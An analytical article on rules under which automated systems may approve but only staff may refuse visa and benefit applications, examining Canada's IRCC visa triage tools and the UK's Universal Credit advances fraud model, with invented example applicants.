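# Automatic Approval and Human Refusal in Visa and Benefit Decisions

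## The rule that machines may approve and only people may refuse

Some governments apply an approvals-only rule to automated decisions in visa and benefit offices. A computer system may approve an application, or settle part of it in the applicant's favour, without staff looking at it, but only a person may refuse. Canada's immigration department follows the rule when it sorts visitor visa applications. The UK Department for Work and Pensions gives similar assurances about Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. A system can pay some advances, which are early, repayable payments to new claimants who cannot wait for their first regular payment, and staff make the refusals.

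Officials offer the rule as reassurance. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, includes the sentence "Our tools do not refuse applications" in its suggested answer. Applicants have little reason to mind a computer granting what they asked for. Those who fear automated government mostly fear a refusal, and officers still make the refusals. The rule may protect applicants or only move careless decision-making to the refusals, depending on what happens to the cases that the system does not approve.

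### What the rule allows

Under the rule, a system can approve a case or pass it to an officer, who can approve or refuse it. The rule settles who may refuse a case but leaves nearly everything else open, including how long a case waits for an officer, what the officer learns about why the system passed it on, and how many cases the system approves. An office could comply fully whether its system approved 5% of applications or 90%.

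Canada also prohibits the system from recommending refusals. The system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications", according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced data analytics to help IRCC officers sort and process temporary resident visa applications* (2022), which announced that the tools were being extended to every visitor visa application from abroad. Under the basic rule alone, an officer could sign a recommended refusal in seconds. Both prohibitions appear to be policy rather than law, since the 2026 briefing note describes section 186.1 of Canada's immigration statute as permitting automated systems to make "a decision or determination" and mentions no restriction to favourable ones.

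An adverse decision refuses, reduces, suspends or ends what a person asked for or already had. A promise about refusals covers only the first of these unless the department making it says otherwise.

### One application in three systems

The rule takes three forms, and an invented case shows how they differ. Marta Oliveira cleans offices part-time and applies to her city for a housing allowance. To qualify, she must earn less than a ceiling, live at the address she gives and have lived in the city for two years. She meets all three conditions. But she changed employers in March, so the tax records show two wages for that month. Together they put her over the ceiling, although the dates show that one job replaced the other. A careful full assessment would approve her, so a refusal would be a wrongful refusal. The opposite error, a wrong approval, is approving someone whom such an assessment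 would have refused.

Suppose first that the city lets its system grant claims without an officer. Had Marta applied in February, the system would have checked her claim against the records, found every condition met and started the payments. She applies in April, and the income check fails. The system cannot refuse her, so it sends her file to the officers' queue with the other cases it could not approve. If the officer who opens it reads the dates, he or she will approve the claim within minutes, and Marta will have lost only the time her file spent waiting.

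A more cautious city might let the system make one favourable finding and leave an officer to finish the case. In February the system would have recorded that Marta's income was low enough, and an officer would then have checked her address and years of residence, and could have refused her on either. In April the officer has to assess all three conditions. Canada's visitor visas work this way. The system can make a positive eligibility determination, a finding that the applicant meets the programme's requirements. An officer then decides on admissibility, which is whether an eligible applicant may still be kept out, for example on security, criminal or health grounds. The officer also makes the final decision and, as Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada pointed out in the 2022 notice, can overturn the finding of eligibility. "Automatic approval" in such a system covers only part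 of the decision, and some people who receive it may still be refused.

In the remaining form, the system screens for risk instead of testing entitlement. The city pays based on what claimants declare, unless the system flags a claim because it resembles earlier claims that turned out to be fraudulent or mistaken. The system refers flagged claims to a member of staff, and the city holds the payment. Marta's claim would look ordinary in February, and the city would pay it. In April, having two employers in one month would raise her risk score, and an officer would receive her file as a suspicious case.

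For Marta, the April result is much the same under the whole grant and the risk screen. She has no money yet, and a person still has to decide her claim. After a failed attempt at a whole grant, the officer knows only that the system could not confirm something, but after a risk flag, the officer knows that the system picked this claimant out. The approvals-only rule permits both because neither is a refusal, although a risk screen is much closer to an unfavourable judgement about the person. A whole grant wrongly approves claims when the records are out of date or incomplete, while a risk screen wrongly approves claims when false declarations look like other people's true ones.

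All three forms involve triage, the sorting of applications into groups that staff or systems then handle differently. Visa triage can use criteria other than urgency, the basis for triage in medicine. Canada's system, for instance, also sorts non-routine applications by complexity before officers see them. Triage doesn't refuse anyone, but it influences which officer opens a file, how soon, and which other files that officer has recently read.

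### What the officer is there to do

The rule has value only if the person who refuses is capable of not refusing. Two different failures can defeat it.

One is rubber-stamping, which means signing a decision without examining the case enough to be able to change it. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, requires human intervention to involve careful analysis of all the available input and output data, "rather than just a token review", by someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision". An officer may fail this test through haste, through lack of training, or because a manager must countersign every departure from the system's result. In Marta's case, the input data include the dates of her two jobs. An officer who refuses her after seeing only the line "income above ceiling" has rubber-stamped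 the system's result, even if the letter to her states that a person decided.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence contradicts it. It can affect a conscientious officer who reads the whole file. Such an officer may notice the dates, recall that the system did not clear the claim, and conclude that something else must be wrong with it. Under an approvals-only rule, this can happen even if the system has produced no unfavourable output, because the officer can treat the absence of an approval as one.

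Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada teaches its officers that the lack of an automatic approval is not a reason to refuse an application. For a separate tool that looks for patterns of fraud, the department withholds the output from the officers who decide individual applications, and describes a two-step process meant to guard against refusals based only on a system's flag. These measures show that the department recognises the risk, but they are weaker evidence that it has contained it, since the briefing note contains no comparison of how officers decide with and without them.

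### The argument for treating approvals and refusals differently

The first argument for the rule is that a wrongful refusal usually hurts the applicant more than a wrongful approval does. A refused claimant may be unable to pay the rent, and a refused visitor may miss a funeral, while a wrongly approved applicant receives something they were not entitled to. Some wrongful approvals do hurt the applicant, however. A claimant who has spent money that the office later reclaims may end up worse off than if the office had refused at once.

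This premise can justify checking refusals but not approvals, even when error rates are the same for both. If a wrong decision does harm h, an officer's check costs c, and the system and the officer err at rates s and p, the check is worth making when (s − p) × h is greater than c. In an invented example, the system errs in 3 cases in 100, the officer errs in 1, and a check costs 30. If a wrong approval does harm of 400, checking an approval prevents harm of 8 on average, so the check is not worth its cost. If a wrongful refusal does harm of 3,000, checking a refusal prevents harm of 60 on average, so the office should pay for the check.

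The same formula shows that the rule depends on two assumptions. The first is that officers err less often than the system, which is a factual question about each office. If they err equally often, s − p is zero, and a human check on refusals achieves nothing, however grave the refusal. The second is that wrong approvals do little harm to anyone, including third parties. A visa issued to a dangerous person may do others harm far above 3,000 on this scale. That is a plausible reason for leaving security and criminality checks with an officer even when a system has already found the applicant eligible.

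Defenders of the rule also claim that an approved applicant has nothing to contest, which is true only of someone who receives everything they asked for. Some applicants are approved only in part, such as those who receive an allowance at a lower rate or a two-week visa when they requested three months. If a department counts these decisions as approvals, its system can issue them, leaving the applicant with a grievance that no person has considered. The rule therefore works as its defenders intend only if "approve" means "grant in full".

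The argument also draws on ordinary administrative fairness, which requires officials to hear people and give them reasons mainly when refusing them. An office about to approve an application seldom has doubts for the applicant to answer, so automating approvals removes little procedure that the applicant would have used. This explains why governments find approvals legally convenient to automate, but it does not establish that the remaining refusals will be fair.

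The last premise, which often goes unstated and is the most open to doubt, is that people whose cases the system does not approve are no worse off than they would have been without it. For this to hold, Marta would have to wait no longer for a decision on her April claim than before, and the officer who opened it would have to give it as much time and as open a mind as when easy and difficult claims arrived mixed together.

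Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada claims that automation in its tool for spousal applications frees resources "so that all applications can benefit", and says that applications without an automated approval go to officers for individual assessment under standard practice. The mechanism is credible, since officers who no longer handle routine files have more hours for the others. But the remaining applicants benefit only if the department keeps those hours for them. Its 2022 notice also presented the system as a way to manage a growing volume of applications, and new applications can absorb the time saved. The notice reported an 87% gain in speed for routine files but gave no figure for the rest, which are the files on which the department's claim depends.

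If the premise is false, the argument from the costs of error counts against the rule. On the invented figures above, each automatic approval saves 30 in officers' time and adds 8 in expected harm, a net gain of 22. One additional wrongful refusal, at 3,000, cancels the gain from about 136 automatic approvals. An office could speed up most of its work, leave every refusal to a person, and still do more harm than before if officers became even slightly more willing to refuse the cases the system referred to them.

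### Older than machine learning

In the 1990s, legislators treated automated approvals more leniently than automated refusals, with credit scoring and similar techniques in mind. Article 15 of the EU's data protection directive, *Directive 95/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1995), gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated such things as their creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Article 15(2)(a) allowed such decisions in entering into or performing a contract if the request "lodged by the data subject, has been satisfied" (the data subject is the person whom the data describe), or if there were suitable safeguards, such as arrangements allowing the person to put their point of view. A bank could therefore let a computer approve a loan application without safeguards, but needed them if the computer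 was to refuse one.

The exception for granted requests covered contracts only. For decisions authorised by law, which would include most decisions on benefits and visas, Article 15(2)(b) required the authorising law to contain safeguards whether the decision granted or refused a request. The UK Parliament extended the exception to these decisions when it put the directive into British law. Section 12 of the *Data Protection Act 1998* allowed people to object in advance to solely automated decisions of the same general kind. Those who had not objected were entitled to be told that a decision had been automated, and then had twenty-one days to require the organisation to reconsider it or decide afresh. These rights did not apply to some decisions that arose in connection with a contract or that legislation authorised or required. Under section 12(7), such a decision was exempt if "the effect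 of the decision is to grant a request of the data subject", or if the organisation had taken steps to safeguard the person's interests, for example by allowing them to make representations.

If Marta had applied for her allowance under that Act, and the income check had counted as an evaluation of her, an automatic grant in February would have been exempt unconditionally. An automatic refusal in April would have been exempt only if the city had taken steps to protect her interests. The Data Protection Act 2018 repealed section 12, headed *Rights in relation to automated decision-taking*, on 25 May 2018. A similar rule still appears in the Cayman Islands Ombudsman's guidance, *Individual rights*, which exempts a decision from the duty to reconsider if it grants the individual's request.

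Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, which replaced the directive's provision, has no special wording for granted requests. The German legislature restored the distinction for insurance only, in Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act, reprinted in the Berlin data protection authority's *Bundesdatenschutzgesetz* (BlnBDI, 2025). For decisions about services under an insurance contract, the right to avoid a solely automated decision does not apply if the person's request was granted ("stattgegeben wurde"). It also does not apply where the insurer applies binding fee rules for medical treatment, but an insurer that does not then grant the claim in full must let the customer obtain human intervention, state their own view and contest the result. The insurer must inform the customer of these rights no later than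 when it tells them of the shortfall.

Each of these three laws allowed a computer to refuse in some circumstances, if the person had a way to respond. Today's approvals-only rule requires a human to make the refusal but does not itself guarantee the applicant a chance to reply before or after it. This is not obviously better for applicants, who might well prefer a computer's refusal with a right to a proper review over an officer's refusal made in two minutes.

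The same asymmetry exists where no computer is involved. Section 170 of the *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001), published by Justice Canada, governs the Refugee Protection Division, the tribunal that decides refugee claims made in Canada. Paragraph (b) requires the Division to hold a hearing. Paragraph (f) lets it "allow a claim" without one, unless the minister has given timely notice of an intention to intervene. The section gives the Division no power to reject a claim without a hearing. The provision already appears in Justice Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2003), the version in force from that year, so it is not a recent response to technology.

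Like the modern rule, the precedent gives favourable decisions a shorter route, but it has two protections that an approvals-only system may lack. The minister, who represents the public interest in avoiding wrong approvals, can stop the short route in any individual case. And Parliament guaranteed a hearing to any claimant whose case the Division does not accept on paper, with a reasonable opportunity to present evidence, question witnesses and make representations. The approvals-only rule guarantees Marta, whose file has gone into the officers' queue, only that a person will make any refusal.

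## How Canada sorts visa applications and approves some automatically

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has sorted visitor visa applications by computer since 2018, and by January 2022 the system had helped process more than a million of them. It approves the eligibility of the simplest applications and leaves the rest to officers. IRCC keeps the sorting rules secret, partly to prevent fraud.

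### The path of an application

Suppose two brothers in India, Anil and Suresh Rao, apply for visas to attend a niece's wedding in Toronto. Anil visited Canada on a visa four years ago, while Suresh has never travelled abroad. Both have steady jobs and plan to go home after the wedding, and an officer who assessed both applications carefully and in full would approve them.

The system starts with the information IRCC holds about each brother. The fullest public list of such information is in IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a similar tool, which handles work permit applications made inside Canada. The list includes the application and its supporting documents, medical examination results, enforcement records from the border agency, and information from police forces and other countries, mainly the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

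Two sets of rules then sort the files. Experienced officers wrote the first set, which picks out complex cases. In *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*, a 2022 brief to the House of Commons immigration committee, the immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo explained that these cases go to officers without passing through the statistical model. The second set comes from machine learning and divides the remaining files into low, medium and high complexity. The system finds the low-complexity applicants eligible, and officers assess the eligibility of everyone else.

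Anil's earlier visa helps him because IRCC's example of a routine application is one from a person it approved to visit in the past ten years. If nothing in his file raises a concern, the system records that he is eligible. An officer then checks his admissibility and makes the final decision. Suresh has no earlier visa, so his file is more likely to reach an officer who must assess his eligibility from the beginning, including whether he will leave Canada when his stay ends. Unless the officer checking Anil's admissibility reopens that question, Anil does not have to persuade an officer that he will leave.

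IRCC still sends "a certain percentage" of files like Anil's, which the system has selected for approval, to full human review, according to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for the same committee. It does this to check that the system is fair and working as intended.

### How the software identifies a routine file

The machine-learned rules come from a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of either-or questions. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on government files obtained through access-to-information requests, describes the method. Commercial software searches past applications for combinations of characteristics associated with approval or refusal. Each path through the questions ends in a group called a leaf, and every application falls into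 exactly one leaf. If the past outcomes in a leaf were consistent enough to pass a "confidence threshold", the software turns the path to that leaf into a rule.

In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 98%. Anil falls into a leaf where officers approved 990 of 1,000 earlier applicants, so the system finds him eligible. His brother Suresh falls into a leaf where officers approved 950 of 1,000. Everyone in that leaf goes to an officer because its 95% approval rate is below the threshold, even though nearly all similar applicants received visas.

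The software predicts what officers would have decided, even when that decision would have been wrong. If officers used to refuse too many applicants from one country, the leaves that contain those applicants will have low approval rates and miss the threshold. The system will not refuse these applicants, but it will send them to officers instead of the faster route, and those officers may still refuse too many of them. Bellissimo raised this concern with the committee, citing a 2021 report on focus groups with IRCC employees that recorded widespread internal references to certain African nations as "the dirty 30".

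According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, lawyers, policy specialists, migration officers and data analysts review each rule before it is used. IRCC also says that every rule has an if-then form that reviewers can read, and that the system cannot create or adopt rules by itself. Outsiders can verify little of this. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study of the visitor visa system, found that IRCC's published assessment refers to bias tests, data checks and change logs but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public.

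The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the visitor visa model in 2018. According to Das and colleagues' summary, the Council praised the decision tree for its transparency and called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear". It also examined the problem that refusals made up a relatively small share of the training data. If officers refuse 10 applicants in 100, a model that approves everyone will match their decisions 90 times in 100 but be useless for sorting. One remedy is under-sampling, which leaves some approved files out of the training data so that refusals make up a larger share. Analysts must then test the resulting rules on files with the true proportion of refusals, because the reduced data exaggerate how common refusals are.

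The Council recommended trying more complex models, such as neural networks, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. The Council also endorsed retraining the model every three months, which keeps the rules up to date. But if IRCC trained new versions on approvals the system had made, the system would increasingly learn from its own output. The files diverted to full human review can reduce this risk, because they supply new decisions by officers on cases the system would have approved.

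The review was favourable but limited in scope. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) page for the visitor visa system acknowledges that the review predates the government's 2019 directive on automated decisions and does not address everything in it. The review dates from 2018, so it could not have examined the model that IRCC added in 2022 for applicants from most of the world. The Council also mainly assessed the modelling, not what officers do with the files that the model leaves to them.

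IRCC has also described the technology inconsistently. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a written reply to Parliament that December, classifies the department's tool for spouses in Canada as artificial intelligence. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, distinguishes automation based on human rules from "intelligent automation", which uses AI for learning and decision-making, and states that the department does not use the latter. The two descriptions are compatible if "intelligent" refers only to systems that change their own rules while in use, but someone who read only the second document could easily conclude that people wrote all the rules.

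### From two countries to many programmes

IRCC began with China and India, which send large numbers of applications. It first tried the system on online applications from China, in 2017 according to Meurrens Law and in 2018 according to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*, and added India in 2018. Nalbandian (2021) reported in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications* that IRCC was running three systems by 2020, two for online applications from China and India and one for applications that Indians lodged at visa centres. Outsiders learned little about the systems at first. Nalbandian asked 198 officials for interviews, and 89% did not agree, many because they feared disclosing confidential information.

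In January 2022 IRCC updated the Chinese and Indian models and introduced a third for all other countries. By then it had spent about 15 million Canadian dollars on advanced analytics over five years. In spring 2021 it had started using a tool for spouses and partners living in Canada. It added tools for visitor records (which let visitors already in Canada stay longer) in October 2022, for International Experience Canada work permits in late 2023, and for spouses and partners abroad in May 2024. The Open Government Portal also lists an assessment, released in November 2025, of a tool for study permit extensions.

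The table draws on IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, the department's own list of its tools.

| Programme | What the system can approve | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas, applications from abroad | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Visitor records | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Spouses and partners, in Canada and abroad | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant | Officers and machine learning |
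| Work permit extensions and post-graduation work permits | Eligibility | Officers |
| International Experience Canada work permits | Eligibility | Officers |
| Privately sponsored refugees | The sponsor's part only | Officers |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine | Eligibility and final approval, with admissibility recorded | Officers |
| Electronic travel authorization | Eligibility, admissibility and final approval | Officers |

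The source of the rules also matters for files the system does not approve. When it launched the visitor record tool, IRCC (2022) said that machine-learned rules could approve eligibility but that only rules developed with officers would sort the remaining files. In its current list, however, the department names both officers and advanced analytics as sources of the sorting rules. Either IRCC has changed its practice or one of the descriptions is wrong. Sorting only by rules developed with officers is safer for applicants, because it keeps a statistical prediction of what officers will do from influencing how they receive the difficult cases.

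IRCC's main evidence that the system works is the 87% gain in speed for routine files that it reported in its January 2022 notice. In its briefing for the parliamentary committee that May, IRCC made the narrower claim that non-complex files "can be assessed for eligibility 87% faster". The figure therefore covers only the eligibility stage for the easiest files, and excludes the admissibility check and the time a file spends waiting for attention.

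Neither document includes the method behind the figure or specifies whether "87% faster" means 87% less time or 87% more files per hour. If an officer used to spend ten minutes on eligibility and five on admissibility, cutting the eligibility time by 87% would reduce the total from 15 minutes to 6.3, a saving of 58%. If the officer instead assessed eligibility at 1.87 times the old rate, the total would fall to about 10.3 minutes, a saving of 31%. The applicant might not notice either saving, since a file can wait for weeks before anyone works on it.

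### Where the system makes the whole grant

The system can grant some applications itself in two programmes. Since 2015, most foreign nationals who do not need a visa have had to obtain an electronic travel authorization before flying to Canada. For some of these applicants, the system approves eligibility and admissibility and grants the authorization. Under the temporary emergency programme for Ukrainians, the system could grant some visas and work permits. IRCC describes the system as "recording" positive admissibility findings in that programme. Applications that triggered a rule left the automated process, but an officer could still approve them.

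Officers wrote all the rules for these two programmes. IRCC uses machine-learned rules to approve eligibility only where an officer still has to check admissibility and make the final decision. This division is sensible because a department can defend an officer's rule by pointing to the condition it tests, such as whether a required document is present. A machine-learned rule rests on a correlation with past approvals, and the officer who sees the file afterwards has a chance to notice where that correlation is misleading.

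The Ukrainian programme also made one of IRCC's assurances out of date. In May 2022 the department told the parliamentary committee that officers "always make the final decision on all temporary resident visa applications". By January 2023, when the assessment of the Ukrainian programme appeared on the Open Government Portal, the system was making the final decision on some of them. The 2026 briefing note contains a narrower assurance, which the department had also given in 2022, that officers make all final decisions to refuse.

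Canadian immigration law does not appear to require IRCC to keep its remaining promise, never to refuse an application automatically. Parliament added section 186.1 to the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act in 2015. Bellissimo told the committee that sections 186.1 and 186.2 let the government use automated systems to make decisions without setting out the limits of that power, and that nobody mentioned artificial intelligence in the parliamentary debates on them. In the 2026 note, IRCC reads section 186.1 the same way and presents never refusing automatically as its own "approach", which it calls "by and large, facilitative". On both readings, a minister could allow automatic refusals without asking Parliament to amend the Act.

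However, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, guidance for all federal departments, would require IRCC to update a system's published assessment if the system's functions changed. The update would make the new policy visible but would not prevent it.

### What officers learn about a file

IRCC has taken two approaches to what its officers see. Das and colleagues report, based on the published assessment, that officers handling visitor visas do not know the rules for sorting or automatic approval and receive no information about the system's analysis. Without that information, they cannot defer to the system's result.

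In practice, officers may know more than this suggests. An officer who has to check only Anil's admissibility can infer that the system found him eligible, while an officer who also has to assess Suresh's eligibility can infer that the system probably did not find Suresh eligible. The second inference is less certain because some applicants the system selected for approval are also sent to full review. These files would protect Suresh better if there were many of them and officers could not tell them from the rest, but IRCC does not disclose how many there are or whether officers can recognise them.

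For work permits inside Canada, IRCC gives officers a spreadsheet with the triage result for each application and key information from the file, which saves them from searching the main case system. The department says it presents the result neutrally, trains officers not to let it influence them and requires them to review the whole application. The user manual describes the triage groups as administrative and as offering "no guidance whatsoever on client risk level".

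This last statement is hard to accept as it stands. IRCC explains in the same assessment that it sorts applications partly by known admissibility concerns, so that difficult cases reach officers with the right expertise. An applicant's group can therefore reflect adverse information about that applicant. Regardless of the manual, an experienced officer will probably notice that some groups contain more troubled files than others. It would be more accurate to tell officers that the group may be informative about the average file in it but doesn't prove anything about the particular file they are reviewing.

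A pilot for spouses and partners in Canada ran from April to October 2021. Meurrens Law reports that seven rules sorted the applications into a "Green Bin" for simple, low-risk cases and a "Standard Bin" for complex ones. The system produced reports to help officers decide eligibility, and IRCC deleted the reports after use. A refused applicant who suspected that the report had influenced the officer would have had no copy to use as evidence.

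IRCC guards against such influence mainly by telling officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. This instruction is sound because the system withholds approval from any file that it cannot confidently match to a group of past approvals. Suresh's group had a 95% approval rate, and the system didn't approve him mostly because of where the threshold was set. A file may also reach an officer because it lacks a document, which the officer can request, or because the case is unusual, which is not a ground for refusal.

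IRCC reports only one outcome for such files, which is that officers approve the majority of the visitor record applications that the tool does not. This is consistent with the instruction, but IRCC gives no figure, and a majority could be 51% or 95%. Meurrens Law published approval rates for each tier of visitor visa applications up to 28 January 2020, so IRCC has been able to count approvals by tier. Even full figures would not be enough to tell whether officers follow the instruction. Approval rates should be lower in the higher tiers if the sorting works, and bias among officers would lower them further. To separate the two effects, IRCC would have to give some officers the triage result, withhold it from others assessing similar files, and compare their refusal rates.

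IRCC takes stronger precautions with its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, the fraud tool whose output it does not share directly with the officers who decide individual applications. The tool, launched in 2023, uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers have confirmed that someone tried to misuse a programme, for example with forged documents. IRCC uses these patterns to select incoming applications for further verification, but the tool does not place warnings on files by itself.

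Of all the Canadian tools, this one comes closest to a risk screen because it singles people out for resembling past offenders. It still complies with the approvals-only rule, because verification is not refusal. But if IRCC asked Suresh's employer to confirm his job and received no reply, the officer would have a reason for doubt that would not have arisen without the tool, even if the officer never saw the score.

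### How the work permit tool scored "little to no impact"

Canadian departments must assess the risks of automated decision systems with a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat assigns points to the answers. The current version has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 safeguard questions, worth up to 77. The risk points make up the raw impact score, and a department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points deducts 15% from it. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level: up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

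The tool for work permits inside Canada received a raw score of 52. Its safeguards earned 35 points, too few for the deduction, so the score did not change and IRCC placed the tool at Level II. A score of 52 would be 31% of the maximum on the current scale, but IRCC used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which may have had a different maximum.

IRCC answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high (adding 4 points), that the system made assessments requiring judgement or discretion (4), and that the area attracted intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation (3). It answered "little to no impact", for 1 point each, to four other questions about the impact on people's rights and freedoms; their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; their health and well-being; and their economic interests. It justified all four answers mainly by saying that the tool only sorts applications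 and approves eligibility, and in two of them it added that the tool cannot refuse anyone.

The two sets of answers are compatible only because they describe different things. The questionnaire asks about the impact of the decision, and a decision on a work permit can determine whether someone keeps a job. IRCC answered these four questions about the tool instead, reasoning that it has no negative impact because officers make every refusal. This holds only if sorting does not affect how officers treat the files that the tool does not approve.

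Other parts of the same assessment undermine that assumption. IRCC expects the tool to make processing more efficient "for all applications" by freeing officers for other cases, so it expects the tool to affect those cases too. The change in officers' workload could also hurt those applicants, for instance if IRCC moves the time saved elsewhere. The department gave 2 points to the delay that clients would suffer if it did not deploy the tool, but did not consider whether some applicants might wait longer once the tool was in use. It also acknowledged that officers "could be unduly influenced by the tools' outputs", which is how a tool that never refuses applications could contribute to a refusal.

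IRCC monitors the tool, but mostly for wrong approvals. Its quality assurance process checks whether officers make the same positive eligibility determinations as the tool. Because this process starts from files that the tool approved, it cannot reveal wrongful refusals among the files that the tool left to officers. The diversion of some visitor visa files to full review has the same limitation.

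The four answers probably did not affect the level. If each had earned 4 points instead of 1, the total would have been 64, or 38% of the current maximum. That is still Level II, since Level III would have required 87. The answers matter more as a record of what IRCC investigated. The department had concluded that a tool that cannot refuse applications cannot do much harm, so it had little reason to measure what happened to applicants the tool did not approve. The score also depends on the tool being unable to refuse, but a Level II rating does not guarantee this because it allows decisions without direct human involvement.

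### What applicants make of it

IRCC also rated the visitor visa system as having "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. Das and colleagues compared this assessment, and the National Research Council's review, with what applicants wrote online. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, the earliest from June 2021. They used software to group the posts by theme into 42 clusters, then closely read the three that were specifically about visitor visas, which contained about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160.

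The researchers describe three gaps between the official account and applicants' experience. The first is in knowledge, because the government's reviewers can read the decision tree but applicants have to guess the criteria from each other's results. One user described a friend who declared 1,500 Canadian dollars when he applied for a transit visa for a four-hour stop in Canada. The refusal letter cited insufficient assets and finances, and the user asked of the 1,500 dollars, "Is this not enough?" Other users advised applicants to document property and get letters from employers. Das and colleagues warn that this guesswork may encourage people to tailor or misrepresent their circumstances, which would give officers more to verify and delay later applications.

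Applicants also believed that their nationality, their travel history and the office handling their case affected the result, while the official documents describe a uniform procedure. The applicants were right about travel history, since IRCC lists earlier approval to visit Canada as a feature of some routine files. The posts cannot establish how much nationality matters.

The last gap concerns the time people spend waiting for a decision. Users compared their waits with the official estimates, which one user said had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Many of the visits had fixed dates. One woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November, and after an earlier refusal she was deciding whether to apply again or wait until the next year. A visa granted in January would have come too late for the birth, but the system would still have recorded an approval. The impact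 assessment includes questions about how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible, but Das and colleagues argue that it neglects the harm done while people wait for the decision.

This is good evidence that applicants find the process opaque and the waiting very hard, but much weaker evidence about triage. People who post in such forums are not typical applicants, and those with a refusal or a long delay have more reason to post. The study does not identify which tier any user's application fell into, so it cannot separate the effects of the system from those of an understaffed office or a strict officer. The posts also date from when the system was already in use, so there is no earlier period for comparison.

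Das and colleagues also argue that triage speeds up applications that were already straightforward and offers limited relief to the rest. They infer this from the system's design and do not measure it. IRCC says the system speeds up routine cases and helps officers focus on complex ones, according to *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, a New Canadian Media article about the study. Comparing processing times before and after the system's introduction, separately for routine and non-routine files, could settle the dispute. A single average could not, because it can fall even when many applicants wait longer. For example, if every application took 100 days before, and half now take 20 days while the other half take 120, the average falls to 70 days.

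## Universal Credit: automatic payment of advances and refusal by staff

Since May 2022, the UK Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to score requests for Universal Credit advances for fraud risk, and staff have reviewed those it rates as high risk. The department has promised that artificial intelligence will not replace human judgement "to determine or deny a payment". This promise fits refusals, which staff make, better than advances that the system pays automatically without human judgement.

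### From request to payment

Denise Clarke, an invented claimant, is 58 and lost her job when the shop where she worked closed. She claims Universal Credit, which makes its first payment after five weeks, and asks for an advance to cover her rent. The advance can be up to her estimated first payment, and she will repay it out of later ones.

The Universal Credit system sends the data in Denise's claim to the model, which estimates the probability that her request is fraudulent. The developers trained the model on the outcomes of past advances, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' transparency record *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025). If her score is below a threshold and no other fraud control flags her request, the department usually pays her the same day without involving staff.

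If her score is above the threshold, the department pauses the payment and refers the request to an employee. Claimants then have to find and provide more evidence, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The employee reviews the information and approves or declines the advance. If the employee declines it, Denise can appeal or ask again, and her Universal Credit claim continues because staff decide her entitlement separately. However, a second request based on the same circumstances may well get a similar score.

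In the transparency record, the department writes under the heading on appeals that "All payment decisions are made by a human". Under the heading on performance, it compares referred requests with those "that are approved automatically". These statements are consistent only if paying Denise automatically is not a payment decision. The department could argue that the model just does not flag her request and that other software pays her. But she gets the money because no control flagged her, and no person has considered whether she should have it. The department could accurately promise that a person makes every decision to decline an advance.

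Automatic payment still helps someone in Denise's position. The department used to require all claimants to attend an appointment and have their circumstances verified before it paid an advance. Now a claimant whose request is not flagged avoids the appointment and usually has the money within a day.

### What each assurance covers

In 2023 an MP asked whether the department would publish details of the algorithms in its advances trials. The minister Tom Pursglove replied that it used data and analytics to identify claims that "may warrant closer inspection" (UK Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2023). He described how claims were selected but not who decided them.

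Andrew Western, another minister, promised "meaningful human input" in a written answer of July 2025, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025). Input can be much less than a decision, although the word "meaningful" has legal significance in UK data protection law. Eleven days earlier, the Department for Work and Pensions had made a stronger promise of "always a human intervention and decision" in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its fairness assessment of the model, which explained that an employee decides each request the model identifies as high risk. By April 2026 a spokesperson had shortened this to "Real people always make the final call", as Trendall reported for Civil Service World in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026). That statement is wrong about advances that the system pays automatically.

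In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and with what results for different groups. The minister Lilian Greenwood gave no numbers and answered that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The words "directly" and "investigation" may make her answer accurate, because the advances model refers requests to an employee for review, while the department's investigations are a separate activity that can lead to criminal sanctions. But a reader who did not know about the advances model could easily conclude that no such model referred anyone to staff.

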